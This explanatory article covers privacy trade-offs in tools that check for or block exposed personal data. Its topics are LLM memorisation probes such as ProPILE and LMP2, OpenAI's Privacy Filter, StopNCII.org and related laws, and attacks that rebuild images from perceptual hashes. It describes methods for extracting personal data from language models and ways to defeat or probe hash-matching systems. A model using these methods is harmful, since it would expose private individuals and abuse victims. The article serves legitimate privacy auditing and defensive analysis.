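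A removal service could ask for less personal information by working in stages. It could search with a name and a state, show the customer what it found, and ask which entries were theirs. The deletion request would then need only a link to the entry. Someone with a common name might have to add a birth year or one old address, and entries under a former name would turn up only if the customer gave that name. Working in stages also takes more of the customer's time, and saving time is much of the reason people pay for these services.

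### Testing what an AI model reveals

A large language model may have learned facts about private individuals from the web pages in its training data. *ProPILE* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that lets people test this with facts about themselves. A person enters details such as their name, email address, home address and telephone number. The tool puts all but one of them into a prompt and measures how likely the model is to produce the missing one.

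Models write text in small pieces called tokens. The probability of producing the whole telephone number is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

Pr(number | other facts) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

The tool compares the probability of the model producing a person's true number with the probability of it producing a number belonging to somebody else. If the true number is more likely, the model has probably linked it to the person. The inverse of the true number's probability is roughly how many attempts it would take to get that number from the model, so 0.01% means about 10,000 attempts.

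The team tested OPT-1.3B, a small open model whose training data anyone could inspect, on 10,000 people whose details appeared in that data. Given five hand-written prompts, the model reproduced exact telephone numbers at a rate of 0.0047%. When a prompt included a person's telephone number as well as their name, the model produced their exact email address five times as often. People who want a more sensitive test therefore have to disclose more personal data.

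Even then, a reassuring result is weak evidence. When Kim and colleagues also trained a prompt on the details of 128 other people, the rate for telephone numbers rose nearly 300-fold, to about 1.3%. This training requires access to the model's internals, which a commercial model's provider has but an outside tester doesn't.

The newest successor is LMP2, which Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, designed for commercial models. It adapts a method from Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, which treats personal data as a link between a person, a property and a value. It works like this:

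1. The user enters a full name, picks three of 50 properties, such as eye colour or date of birth, and types in the true values.
2. The tool cuts each value to its first two characters and generates 20 random two-character decoys.
3. It inserts each fragment into five differently worded sentences, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and asks the model to complete the last word. One property with one true value takes 105 queries.
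4. It compares the answers with those for an unnamed "this person", to discount what the model would say about anybody.
5. It shows the user the leading answers and how strongly the model favoured one of them.

In a study of 303 people in the European Union, 45% of the top guesses by OpenAI's GPT-4o were correct. The results varied widely between properties:

| Property | People who tested it | Correct guesses |
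|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 51 |
| Eye colour | 54 | 39 |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 7 |
| Residence | 24 | 7 |
| Date of birth | 44 | 2 |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0 |
| Phone number | 4 | 0 |

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model has learned anything about the person. For example, it presumably scored seven out of eight on killings by answering zero. A name can also help it guess. Accuracy was 50.3% among people who thought their name revealed their background, and 28.4% among the others. Staufer and Morehouse doubt that simple guessing explains the results, because GPT-4o also did well on less common traits such as blue eyes. But the fragments are also hints, since hardly any eye colour except blue begins with "bl". The comparison with "this person" should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all. The low scores for birth dates and telephone numbers,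 which are much harder to guess, suggest that GPT-4o had memorised few such details about these people.

LMP2 keeps the full values in the user's browser but sends the name and the fragments to the company that runs the model. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) states that cutting the values short is not a privacy measure. The decoys don't hide much either, because every letter decoy contains at least one vowel, so a fragment without one, such as "bl", "br" or "gr", must come from the user. For sexual orientation, two letters generally reveal the answer. The company's retention rules determine how long it keeps these queries.

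This may be why people avoided testing the facts they had most reason to check. In an earlier survey of 155 people, telephone numbers and medical conditions were among the facts that worried respondents most, yet fewer than 3% of the tool's users tested either one.

Running the probe on a model downloaded to one's own computer keeps the facts on that computer. garak, a tool for testing language models, includes ProPILE's prompts, and its documentation warns that a model can produce the right detail by coincidence. A local test covers only the local model, so a clean result doesn't rule out exposure in a commercial model. On facts about famous people, the three small open models that Staufer and Morehouse ran locally averaged 0.22 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of answers that are right with the share of true facts the model finds. The larger commercial models averaged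 0.48.

To check a commercial model while disclosing less, a person can give it only their name, ask for the missing fact, and compare the answer with the truth offline. The provider still learns who is asking and about which fact, but not the fact itself. Based on ProPILE's measurements, this method would find far fewer leaked email addresses than a prompt that also contained the person's telephone number.

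### Finding personal data in text with Privacy Filter

In 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that marks personal data in text so that people can remove it before they publish the text or send it to a hosted service. It looks for eight kinds of data: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It can't detect whether any of this data has already leaked. The model is small enough to run entirely on the user's computer, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), of which it uses 50 million at a time.

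On a benchmark called PII-Masking-300k, OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 98.04% of the personal data, and 94.04% of what it marked was correct, for an F1 score of 96%. OpenAI also reports 97.43% on a corrected version, after its team found labelling errors by reviewing examples the model had apparently got wrong (*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, 2026). Such a review tends to raise the score because it leaves out cases where the model made the same mistake as the labels. The benchmark text is also synthetic. On one specialised task, the model scored 54% before OpenAI trained it further on similar examples and 96% afterwards.

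If the filter misses 2% of identifiers independently of one another, it has only about a 36% chance of catching all 50 in a long document. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references, makes more mistakes in short passages, and may vary in accuracy between languages. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an outside evaluation on 32 datasets, found email addresses the easiest to detect and people's names the hardest. In a later comparison, *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), Privacy Filter found 99.4% of email addresses even at a setting that allowed few false alarms.

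OpenAI says the filter "is not an anonymization tool". For example, it has no category for health, so a message about an illness still describes the illness after the filter removes the name. The filter also can't make a ProPILE test on a hosted model private, because it would mask the facts the test needs.

### Deciding whether a check is worth it

Sharing personal data to check whether it has been exposed is worthwhile only if the result could change what the person does, sharing less data would not give the same result, and the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm from sharing it.

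Let *p* be the chance that the person's data is exposed, *c* the burden of taking a protective step, and *h* the loss that the step would prevent if the data is exposed. If exposure is unlikely and the person would otherwise do nothing, an accurate check is worth *p* × (*h* − *c*) on average. If exposure is likely enough that the person would take the step anyway, the check only helps them avoid taking it needlessly, which is worth (1 − *p*) × *c* on average. In either case, the check is worthwhile only if its value exceeds the chance that someone misuses the query multiplied by the harm that would follow.

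The Equifax page falls under the second case. The protective step was a credit freeze, which stops most lenders from seeing a person's credit file, making it hard for a thief to borrow in their name. The breach affected about 143 million of 250 million American adults, so *p* was about 0.57. If a freeze cost $30 in fees and trouble, an accurate lookup would have saved 0.43 × $30, or about $13. If losing the six digits to a fake page would cost $1,000 on average, the lookup was worth using only when the chance of losing them was below 1.3%.

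That calculation assumes an accurate answer. The page gave the same reply to a made-up surname as to a real one, so nobody could safely rely on it to skip the freeze, and the lookup saved nothing. It was better to freeze the credit file without using the lookup. A freeze also requires identifying details, but they go to credit agencies that already have them, and anyone who got a "yes" from the page would have had to give the agencies those details anyway.

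## Reporting an intimate image so that it can be blocked

To block a nude photo, a platform has to recognise that specific photo, so the person reporting it can't hide among many other people as someone checking a password can. The photos people report this way are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning nude or sexual images that someone shares, or threatens to share, without the consent of the person shown.

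### Facebook's pilot

In November 2017 Facebook began a small trial for Australians who feared that someone, often a former partner, would post an intimate picture of them. Facebook already removed such pictures after a report, and hashed them to catch further copies. The trial let people act before anyone had posted anything. As Facebook's head of safety Antigone Davis explained in *The Facts*, it worked like this:

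1. The person filled in a form on the website of the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator.
2. They sent the picture to themselves on Messenger, Facebook's chat service, so that Facebook could tell which picture they meant.
3. The Commissioner's office told Facebook about the form. The office never had access to the picture.
4. A trained Facebook employee looked at the picture and made a hash of it.
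5. Facebook kept the hash and compared it with new uploads. If one matched, Facebook refused to post it.
6. Facebook sent word through the email address on the form and asked the person to delete the picture from the Messenger thread. Once they had, Facebook deleted it from its servers.

The last step made deletion depend on the victim, so if someone missed the email or couldn't face opening the thread again, their intimate photo apparently stayed on Facebook's servers.

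Facebook changed the procedure the next year. NDTV (2018) reported in May that the pilot had expanded to Canada, the UK and the US. By June, according to Gizmodo (2018), people sent their pictures through a single-use encrypted link, a team of five employees reviewed them, and Facebook deleted them within seven days. The seven-day limit dealt with the deletion problem, but an employee still saw every picture.

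### The argument over human review

Davis doesn't explain why anyone had to look at the pictures. In *Facebook's Initiative Against "Revenge Porn"* (2017), a security researcher says that without review, people might submit pictures of somebody else, such as an ex's new partner. A reviewer can easily see whether a picture is intimate, but confirming that it shows the sender is much harder, because face matching makes mistakes and many intimate pictures don't include a face.

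The researcher asked whether having employees view the image was itself exploitative, and suggested dividing the work so that one employee would check identity by seeing only the face and a second would see the rest of the picture with the face hidden. People might also want to choose the reviewer's gender. The researcher worried more about fake sites. The pilot asked people to fill in a government form and message themselves a nude photo, both unusual requests, and a criminal could imitate either request. The confirmation email was another weak point, since former partners often know or can guess a password.

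Critics of the pilot asked why Facebook couldn't let people make the hash on their own devices. Facebook replied that this would mean publishing the hashing method, which would help people evade it. The researcher was not entirely convinced, because cryptographers have held since 1883 that a good system should stay secure even when an enemy knows how it works. But the researcher still gave "guarded approval", because keeping the method secret did little harm: if it leaked, victims would be no worse off than before the pilot.

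Several advocates for victims supported the pilot more warmly. Cindy Southworth, who founded a project on technology and domestic violence, argued in Davis's post that showing a picture to one trained professional was far better than having friends, relatives and colleagues see it. *Facebook’s Proactive Approach to Addressing Nonconsensual Distribution of Intimate Images*, from American campaigners against domestic violence, argues that survivors deserve a way to keep a picture from appearing at all, as well as the chance to hold the abuser accountable. A survey quoted in Meta's *NCII pilot history* showed the need for help, with 55% of local domestic violence organisations in the US saying they were helping victims whose abusers posted intimate images.

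The advocates Davis quoted belonged to a working group that Facebook had consulted, and Southworth later became head of women's safety at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Even so, Southworth's comparison is right for someone facing a credible threat, though it is less persuasive for someone with only a vague worry, whose picture no stranger would otherwise have seen.

The pilot was still running in March 2019, when Facebook's *Detecting Non-Consensual Intimate Images and Supporting Victims* announced software that looks for nude or nearly nude pictures posted without permission. Staff review what it finds. Facebook explained that many victims are afraid to report, and others don't know that a picture is circulating. Victims don't have to submit anything to the software, but it has to examine other users' pictures. According to Meta's history, the pilot is no longer active, and its work became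 part of another service, StopNCII.org, in 2021. The history doesn't include the number of people who used the pilot or the number of uploads it stopped.

### Making the hash on the victim's device

Meta developed StopNCII.org with SWGfL, a British charity that also runs the Revenge Porn Helpline. Anyone in the world can use it to register a nude or sexual image of themselves, provided they were an adult when it was made. *How StopNCII.org Works* and the site's *FAQ* describe the process:

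1. The person selects up to 20 pictures or videos on their own phone or computer.
2. The device computes a hash of each. For photos it uses PDQ or PhotoDNA, two perceptual hashes, and for videos it uses MD5, a cryptographic one. The hashes go to StopNCII.org, and the pictures stay where they are.
3. The person receives a case number and a PIN. SWGfL can't recover either of them.
4. StopNCII.org passes the hashes to the participating platforms, and later to any that join.
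5. Each platform compares the hashes with what people upload. Reddit, for example, keeps its own copy of the list, updates it regularly and checks live traffic against it.
6. If an upload matches, the platform's moderators look at it and remove it if it breaks the platform's rules.
7. The person can check on the case or withdraw it. Withdrawing removes every hash in the case, though platforms that have already received them reserve the right to go on enforcing their policies.

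Facebook's objection to hashing on people's own devices had evidently lost its force by then, and Facebook had published PDQ's code in 2019.

Moderators now review a picture when an upload matches it rather than when it is reported, so they see only pictures that somebody has already tried to put on their platform. *Facebook's Initiative Against "Revenge Porn"* considered this arrangement in 2017 and doubted it because moderators would have to respond almost at once to each match. It also might spare few pictures from review, since few people would submit such pictures unless they were fairly sure that somebody was going to post them.

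The second reason has not held up well. By the end of August 2025, people had opened 743,449 cases and registered 1,850,816 hashes, and by SWGfL's count the platforms had confirmed 37,772 matches. Even if every match was for a different picture, only 2% of the hashes were matched. If employees had reviewed every picture in advance, they would have looked at about 49 for each confirmed match. The researcher may still have been right about Facebook's pilot, because having to show the picture to an employee must have put off most people who didn't face a definite threat.

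In the pilot, an employee had approved each hash beforehand, so Facebook could refuse a matching upload automatically. A StopNCII.org partner that wants a moderator to look first must either hold the upload or leave it visible until then. The *FAQ* says in one answer that a matching image is removed and in others that the platform reviews it, so platforms probably handle matches differently.

### How much StopNCII.org blocks

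According to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025), the service had supported more than 785,000 cases by November 2025, and the number of images had almost doubled in a year. The word "protect" in the title overstates what the service does, because a registered hash has an effect only if somebody uploads the picture to a platform that uses the list.

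Around the end of 2024, SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect Over 1,000,000 Images Online* listed 12 partners, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, Snap, OnlyFans, Pornhub and Microsoft's search engine Bing, and announced two more. Bluesky, F2F.com and SafetyKit joined in 2025, and Google agreed that year to use the hashes in its search engine. A search engine can only hide a picture from its results, so the picture stays on the site that hosts it.

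The figure of 37,772 confirmed matches is almost certainly too low a measure of what the service has done. Microsoft said that by August 2024 it had acted on 268,899 images in Bing alone. Bing may not report its results back, or it may count every copy of a picture that appears on many sites. The two numbers are too far apart to combine into a reliable total.

Reporting images to websites one by one still gets many of them removed. Mortimer writes in *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* that the helpline's staff reported about 25,000 images to websites that year and that over 94% had come down. This work begins after an image is public, and it is slow because copies spread from site to site and staff have to report each one. But it doesn't require the site to have joined a blocking program.

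### What the design collects and what it misses

StopNCII.org doesn't ask for a name or telephone number. It stores the hashes grouped by case, so its records show how many pictures each person was worried about. It keeps visitors' network addresses in log files for up to 30 days and says it doesn't link them to cases. But if the case records include exact times, anyone with access to both could probably match many of the addresses to cases. If someone chooses to have their case number emailed to them, a separate system keeps their email address for three days. The email may stay in their mailbox much longer, where a partner who knows the password can find it.

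There is no account, so someone who loses the case number or PIN can never check the case or withdraw it. SWGfL can't help because it can't tell whose case it is. This also protects a victim whose abuser might pose as them and ask for the hashes to be deleted.

An abuser who has the photo could check whether the victim has registered it by uploading it to a participating platform from a throwaway account. If the platform removes the photo at once, the abuser can guess that the victim has registered it. This risk exists whether or not anyone can turn a hash back into a picture.

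The larger gaps are in coverage:

- The victim needs a copy of the picture. Someone whom an abuser filmed secretly generally has none, and 7% of the women who contacted the helpline in 2025 reported secret filming or watching. People who discover a sexual deepfake (a fake image made with AI) can hash it only if they can get hold of it. Victims of sexual blackmail over a video call may have nothing except screenshots, which may not stop the video.
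- Edited copies can escape. The *FAQ* warns that cropping or a filter may defeat the match. For videos the problem is worse, because with a cryptographic hash such as MD5, trimming a second from the end is enough.
- Only participating platforms check the list. Telegram and X, which together accounted for about 14% of the locations where the helpline's clients had found their images, were not among SWGfL's listed partners at the end of 2024.
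- Encrypted messages are out of reach. Private channels such as email, texts and direct messages made up 19.6% of the locations.
- The picture must be nude or sexual. The helpline received 39 reports in 2025 about pictures that were intimate only by the standards of the victim's culture, such as one of a woman without her usual hijab. StopNCII.org doesn't accept these.

### False and malicious submissions

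StopNCII.org's staff don't see the pictures, so they can't tell whether a hash represents a nude photo, a newspaper cartoon or a rival's advertisement. The site asks people whether they are in the picture and whether it shows nudity or a sexual act, but people can lie in their answers.

A false hash has no effect until somebody uploads the picture it represents. If the picture is a cartoon, the moderator who reviews the match will see the mistake and leave the picture up. Platforms can also mark the hash as a false positive for the other partners to see. For smaller platforms that can't review many matches, SWGfL has been preparing a way to use only hashes that a platform or a trusted charity has confirmed. A victim's hash would then take longer to reach those platforms.

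Moderators have more trouble with a picture that is intimate but lawful. Suppose someone with a grudge registers photos that an adult performer sells online. The moderator sees a nude picture that matches a hash, as they would if the report were legitimate. StopNCII.org has no record of who submitted it, so the moderator can't find out whether the performer did. A platform that has verified its performers' identities can at least ask the uploader, but on other platforms the performer has to appeal.

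The reviewers in Facebook's pilot, who looked at every picture in advance, would not necessarily have caught malicious reports either. They could have rejected a cartoon before it reached the list, but the company never explained how they would confirm that a picture showed the person who sent it.

SWGfL says it has seen no evidence of malicious use and that no partner has complained about false positives, which is mildly reassuring. Malicious submissions that never match a picture would go unnoticed, but they do no harm. The concern is that moderators may have taken down lawful nude pictures in error, because a platform would count those removals as successes unless the uploader objected.

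### Images of people under 18

StopNCII.org turns away anyone who was under 18 in the picture, even if they are an adult now. It sends them to Take It Down, a service run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit that receives reports of child sexual abuse online. Take It Down works in much the same way. The person's device makes the hash, and NCMEC passes it to participating platforms without receiving the picture.

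Hashing on the device matters even more for images of minors, because of the law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). An adult could legally send Facebook a nude self-portrait in 2017, but a 15-year-old who did so could technically have been distributing CSAM. Knowingly possessing such material is a crime in the US and most other countries, and Facebook would also have had to report the picture to NCMEC and preserve it, rather than delete it as intended. Facebook avoided the problem by accepting only adults.

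A reporting service for children can include human review if the reviewers have special legal standing, as they do in Britain. Under-18s there can use Report Remove to report sexual pictures of themselves. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works with the police to remove CSAM, assess the pictures. IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* says analysts confirmed CSAM in 1,175 of these reports in 2025, up 83% on 2024. About a third involved sexual extortion. A stranger sees the picture, but platforms get a hash that an expert has checked, so they have less need to look at the picture themselves before blocking it.

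### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, passed in 2025, has nearly the same name as NCMEC's service but works quite differently. It gives victims a right to have a picture removed, and it requires them to identify themselves to get it. Platforms that host users' content have had to comply since May 2026. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, one company's reporting page, lists what a valid request must contain:

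- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information to find the picture, such as its web address
- a short statement, made in good faith, that the person in it did not consent to its publication
- contact details

The platform must remove the picture, and copies of it, within 48 hours of receiving a valid removal request. This also applies to deepfakes, according to FTC advice reprinted as Hays Post's *FTC: Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026). Registering a hash with StopNCII.org or NCMEC doesn't start the 48 hours, because a valid request must include a signature and the picture's location, and a hash has neither. Someone whose picture is already online therefore needs to send the platform a request as well.

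The FTC enforces the duty, and in May 2026 it sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims to use the agency's site, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, if a platform had neither removed a picture nor replied after 48 hours. There still seems to be little public evidence on how often platforms miss the deadline or remove lawful pictures.

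False requests are likely to succeed more often under the Act than through StopNCII.org. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves a picture up, but the Act protects it from liability for removing one in good faith, even if the request turns out to be wrong. The Act also gives the uploader no formal procedure to contest a removal. A cautious platform with many requests and 48 hours to act on each will often remove a picture before checking the request.

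The signature does little to stop a liar, who can type any name. When an honest complainant gives a real name, the platform has a record connecting it to the web address of a nude picture. The platform may be a pornography site that has ignored the victim's earlier messages. Playboy's page lets an authorised representative make the request. If the representative's contact details are enough, a victim can avoid giving the site their own by having a lawyer or support organisation make the request. Using an email address created for the purpose also helps.

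Demanding an identity document from everyone who reports an image would probably do more harm than good. Suppose that 1 request in 100 is false, and that the demand stops all the false ones but also deters 10% of genuine complainants. It would turn away about ten victims for every wrongful removal it prevented. A platform can also restore a picture it removed by mistake, but a picture it leaves up may spread to sites it doesn't control. Even a few days' removal is a real loss for someone who earns a living from such pictures, so uploaders need a quick appeal. A reasonable compromise is to ask the complainant for proof of identity only if the uploader disputes the removal, and to let a representative provide it.

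### Hash matching in UK law

Britain has gone further and expects platforms to look for these images without waiting for a complaint. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends hash matching with a database at least as good as StopNCII.org's, a measure that took effect on 30 September 2026. According to Ofcom (2026), a platform can use another method if it proves that the method works equally well, and a platform that fails in its legal duties risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

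Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) applies the measure to services with a high risk of this abuse if they mainly host pornography, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK. The measure also covers large services with a medium risk. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) adds large general search engines.

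The rules cover hashes of pictures that nobody has reviewed. They call a hash "verified" if someone had established that the picture was abusive by the time its hash entered the database. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the platform must review the upload. It may then remove further matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the system. If it finds that a hash doesn't represent an abusive image, it should take reasonable steps to have the hash removed from the database.

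Perceptual hashes complicate that last step, because a harmless beach photo might look similar enough to match the hash of a victim's nude picture. If the platform took this as proof that the hash was false, the victim would lose their protection. The code therefore allows a platform to treat a harmless match as proof only if it reasonably believes the two hashes are identical.

Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) says that platforms will probably need more human review if they use unverified hashes or set the software to catch as many copies as possible. Ofcom asks them to consider how a mistake could harm the uploader, including through lost income, and how quickly they could reverse it. They can justify less review when the system is reliable and waiting for a moderator would leave an abusive picture online.

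Connecting to StopNCII.org takes a platform fairly little work. The chief executive of OnlyFans told a parliamentary committee that it took about 80 hours of engineering at first, and then four or five hours a month. By late October, Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reported contact with 25 high-risk services and formal investigations into the providers of two unnamed pornography sites. Several services were adopting StopNCII.org's system. Several others had blocked visitors from the UK, which keeps British users from coming across the images but leaves them available everywhere else.

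Ofcom plans to consult by the end of 2026 on a 48-hour removal rule like the American one. Mortimer reports that the new Crime and Policing Act will also require hashing these images, sharing the hashes across the industry, and keeping a register of confirmed NCII. "Confirmed" presumably means that somebody will have looked at each picture on the register. The register could supplement StopNCII.org's list if victims can still submit hashes without showing the pictures. But if platforms rely on the register alone, victims will again have to show their pictures to a stranger before platforms will block the images.

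Image matching mostly doesn't cover private messages. Ofcom names instant messaging as one of the two sectors at particularly high risk, but its matching measure applies only to content that people share publicly. On an encrypted service, the operator can't see the pictures people send, so the comparison would have to happen on the sender's or recipient's phone.

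## What an image fingerprint reveals about the image

NCMEC tells users of Take It Down, its service for under-18s, that nobody can recreate a picture from its hash. Teenagers rely on that promise when they submit hashes of their nude pictures. It would be true, for practical purposes, of a cryptographic hash, but Take It Down uses a perceptual hash called PDQ. To recognise resized copies of a picture, PDQ has to keep some information about what the picture looks like.

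### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, explained that Facebook was publishing its matching software so that smaller developers and non-profits could use it too. Anyone can therefore compute the PDQ hash of any picture. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* illustrates the process, which goes like this:

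1. The software shrinks the picture to at most 512 × 512 pixels.
2. It discards the colour and keeps only the brightness of each pixel.
3. It blurs the picture and shrinks it again, to 64 × 64 pixels.
4. It applies a discrete cosine transform. This describes the picture as a sum of fixed wave patterns, from one broad change between light and dark to fine ripples. Each pattern gets a number, its coefficient, for how strong it is and which way round it lies.
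5. It keeps the coefficients of the 256 broadest patterns and finds their median.
6. It writes 1 for each coefficient above the median and 0 for each of the others. The resulting 256 bits fit into 64 hexadecimal characters.

Coefficients can be positive or negative, and their median is generally close to zero, so each bit mostly records the direction of a pattern, such as whether the top or the bottom of the picture is lighter. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, because a nearly blank picture has too little structure for a reliable hash.

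Among other perceptual hashing tools, Microsoft's PhotoDNA produces a 1,152-bit hash and Apple's NeuralHash a 96-bit one, according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024). Ofcom says PhotoDNA divides the picture into squares and records roughly how sharply the brightness changes in each. NeuralHash uses a neural network.

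### How close two hashes must be

To compare two PDQ hashes, a platform counts the bits that differ. For example, 10110010 and 10010011 differ in two places. Under the usual rule, two pictures count as a match if 31 or fewer of the 256 bits differ.

Suppose each of the 256 bits had an independent 50% chance of differing between two unrelated pictures. The number of differing bits would average 256 × ½ = 128, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. A result of 31 differing bits would be about 12 standard deviations below the average, and the chance of 31 or fewer would be roughly 1 in 10³⁷.

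Real photos fit this model well on average but badly at the extremes. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, compared about 50 million pairs of Flickr photos. The PDQ distances averaged 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8.2. If the bits were independent, the closest pair would have been about 84 bits apart, but it was only 10 bits apart. The researchers had removed only exact duplicate files, so that pair may have been two versions of one photo. However, in a sample of 12.5 million pairs of compressed photos, the closest pair was 64 bits apart, compared with about 86 expected for independent bits.

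The bits aren't independent because many photos share a layout, such as a bright sky at the top or a person in the middle, and each layout sets several bits together. When McKeown and Buchanan added the same black border to every photo, the average distance between unrelated photos fell to about 123 bits. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of images for training AI, reports a similar problem with pHash, an older 64-bit relative of PDQ. At looser thresholds, pHash starts to group unrelated pictures that share a layout.

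Even a very low false-match rate produces many false matches on a large platform. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, set PDQ's threshold to allow one false match in ten million comparisons. When they compared 26,820 new queries with a registry of about 99,000 product photos, 267 still matched something, largely near-copies of the same design. A platform that checks a million uploads a day against two million hashes makes 2 × 10¹² comparisons, which would produce 200,000 false matches a day at that rate. To get only two, it would need a rate of 1 in 10¹², far lower than the benchmark could measure. This estimate is pessimistic, because a product catalogue probably contains more near-copies than ordinary uploads do.

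*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) says that platforms set their matching thresholds for very high precision, so moderators review fewer innocent pictures but more altered copies go undetected. Researchers have shown that people can deliberately alter pictures to avoid a match or force a false one, though the paper reports no known real-world attack in over a decade of use.

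### Why a tolerant hash keeps information

In McKeown and Buchanan's tests, saving a photo at low quality changed 2.4 bits of its PDQ hash on average. Enlarging it by half changed 6, and reducing it to a thumbnail changed 18 or 19. The other bits stayed the same because they describe broad patterns of light and dark, which these edits hardly affect. Anyone who holds the hash can read this description of the photo's light and dark areas.

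A PDQ hash is only 256 bits long. A 64 × 64 greyscale thumbnail with 256 shades takes 32,768 bits, 128 times as many. In principle, 256 bits are plenty to single out one photo among all that people have ever taken, but far too few to describe it. Anyone rebuilding the picture from its hash has to fill in the rest from knowledge of what such pictures usually look like.

PDQ also loses small details. The finest patterns it records switch between light and dark about every sixteenth of the picture's width. If a face takes up a tenth of the width, the hash contains practically nothing about its features.

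### Attempts to rebuild pictures from their hashes

Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, tested Take It Down's promise. They confirmed from the site's code that it uses PDQ, then attempted hash inversion, which means approximating a picture from its perceptual hash alone. They attacked PDQ, PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and aHash, a simple hash that records which parts of a picture are brighter than average.

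They used Pix2Pix, an image-generating model in which two neural networks train against each other: one generates a picture from a hash, and the other learns to distinguish that picture from the real photo. For each type of hash, they trained a model on 1,000 photos from CelebA, a public collection of more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities' faces. They gave the model each hash as a grid of black and white squares, or grey squares for PhotoDNA. Training took about 86 hours on a graphics processor from 2015, so someone with an ordinary gaming computer could carry out the attack.

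The team then gave the models hashes of other faces. In the examples they published, a viewer could make out hair colour and length, the shape of the face and some of the background. The team judged the PhotoDNA results the best. The faces rebuilt from PDQ hashes looked smooth and realistic but tended to resemble the originals less. PDQ discards colour, so its hash can suggest at most whether hair is light or dark, and the other colours in the rebuilt face are guesses.

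The researchers measured the likeness by hashing each rebuilt picture and its original, then counting the bits that matched. The table gives the average percentage of matching bits.

| Hash the model started from | Agreement under aHash | Under PDQ | Under NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| aHash | 96.4 | 57.7 | 68.1 |
| PDQ | 65.6 | 54.8 | 59.9 |
| NeuralHash | 71.4 | 53.2 | 72.6 |
| PhotoDNA | 87.0 | 61.3 | 73.9 |

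The PDQ or NeuralHash codes of two unrelated photos agree in about half of their bits, so Hawkes and colleagues are wrong to argue that even a score of about 50% means the model got half of the picture's features right. The codes of two faces in the same position probably agree in more, but the study gives no score for a pair of different faces. The average picture rebuilt from a PDQ hash scored 54.8%, which means its hash differed from the original's in 116 bits. The closest differed in 78 bits, so none would have counted as a match on a platform.

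The low score doesn't show that PDQ is safe, though. The model was given the original's PDQ hash, and any picture with exactly that hash would have scored 100%. The model evidently used only a little of the information in the hash, and a better model could use more.

Madden and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year, that the hashes protect privacy well enough. They trained a different kind of network on handwritten digits, on CelebA faces and on STL-10, a collection of varied photos of animals and vehicles. They scored the rebuilt images by structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. PhotoDNA averaged 0.79 on digits, 0.57 on faces and 0.41 on the varied photos, while PDQ averaged 0.44 on faces and 0.26 on the varied photos. They recovered nothing meaningful from the varied photos, even after reducing them to black and white. They had some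 success with digits and faces, but only from PhotoDNA hashes, and nobody could have recognised the person from the rebuilt face.

The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Both produced face-like pictures from the hashes of faces, and neither showed that someone could identify a stranger from them. Hawkes and colleagues counted reproducing features such as hair and face shape as a success, while Madden and colleagues asked whether the face was recognisable.

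The attacker's knowledge of the pictures explains most of the remaining difference. An attacker who knows that every picture is a centred portrait of a face can produce a nearly plausible picture before looking at the hash. With STL-10, the attacker can't assume much about the layout. Someone who stole StopNCII.org's list would be in between. They would know that the pictures are nude or sexual, but such pictures vary far more in pose and framing than celebrity portraits do. A former partner would know more, perhaps including what the victim and the room look like. Neither study tested nude pictures, although Hawkes and colleagues cite research in which generative models handled whole bodies as well as faces.

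Later experiments also show how much the attacker's own pictures matter. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) varied how much information leaked about a picture. With 8 bits, most of the rebuilt handwritten digits were wrong, but with 30 bits all six in the example were right. For faces, one measure of quality stopped improving at about 70 bits because the attacker's collection contained no near-duplicate of the face. A PDQ hash is 256 bits long, but it carries less information than that because many of its bits depend on each other.

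Kazempourradi and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They trained a decoder on the hashes of 100,000 pictures, used it to rebuild thumbnails of 5,000 others, and searched for each original using its rebuilt thumbnail. For PDQ, the search found the right picture in 0.2% of cases, or about 10 pictures, where guessing would have found one. Longer descriptions from neural networks leaked more. Thumbnails rebuilt from them had recognisable colours and layouts, and the search found the right picture in up to 1.9% of cases. The pictures were product photos, often on a white background, so these percentages may not apply to photos of people.

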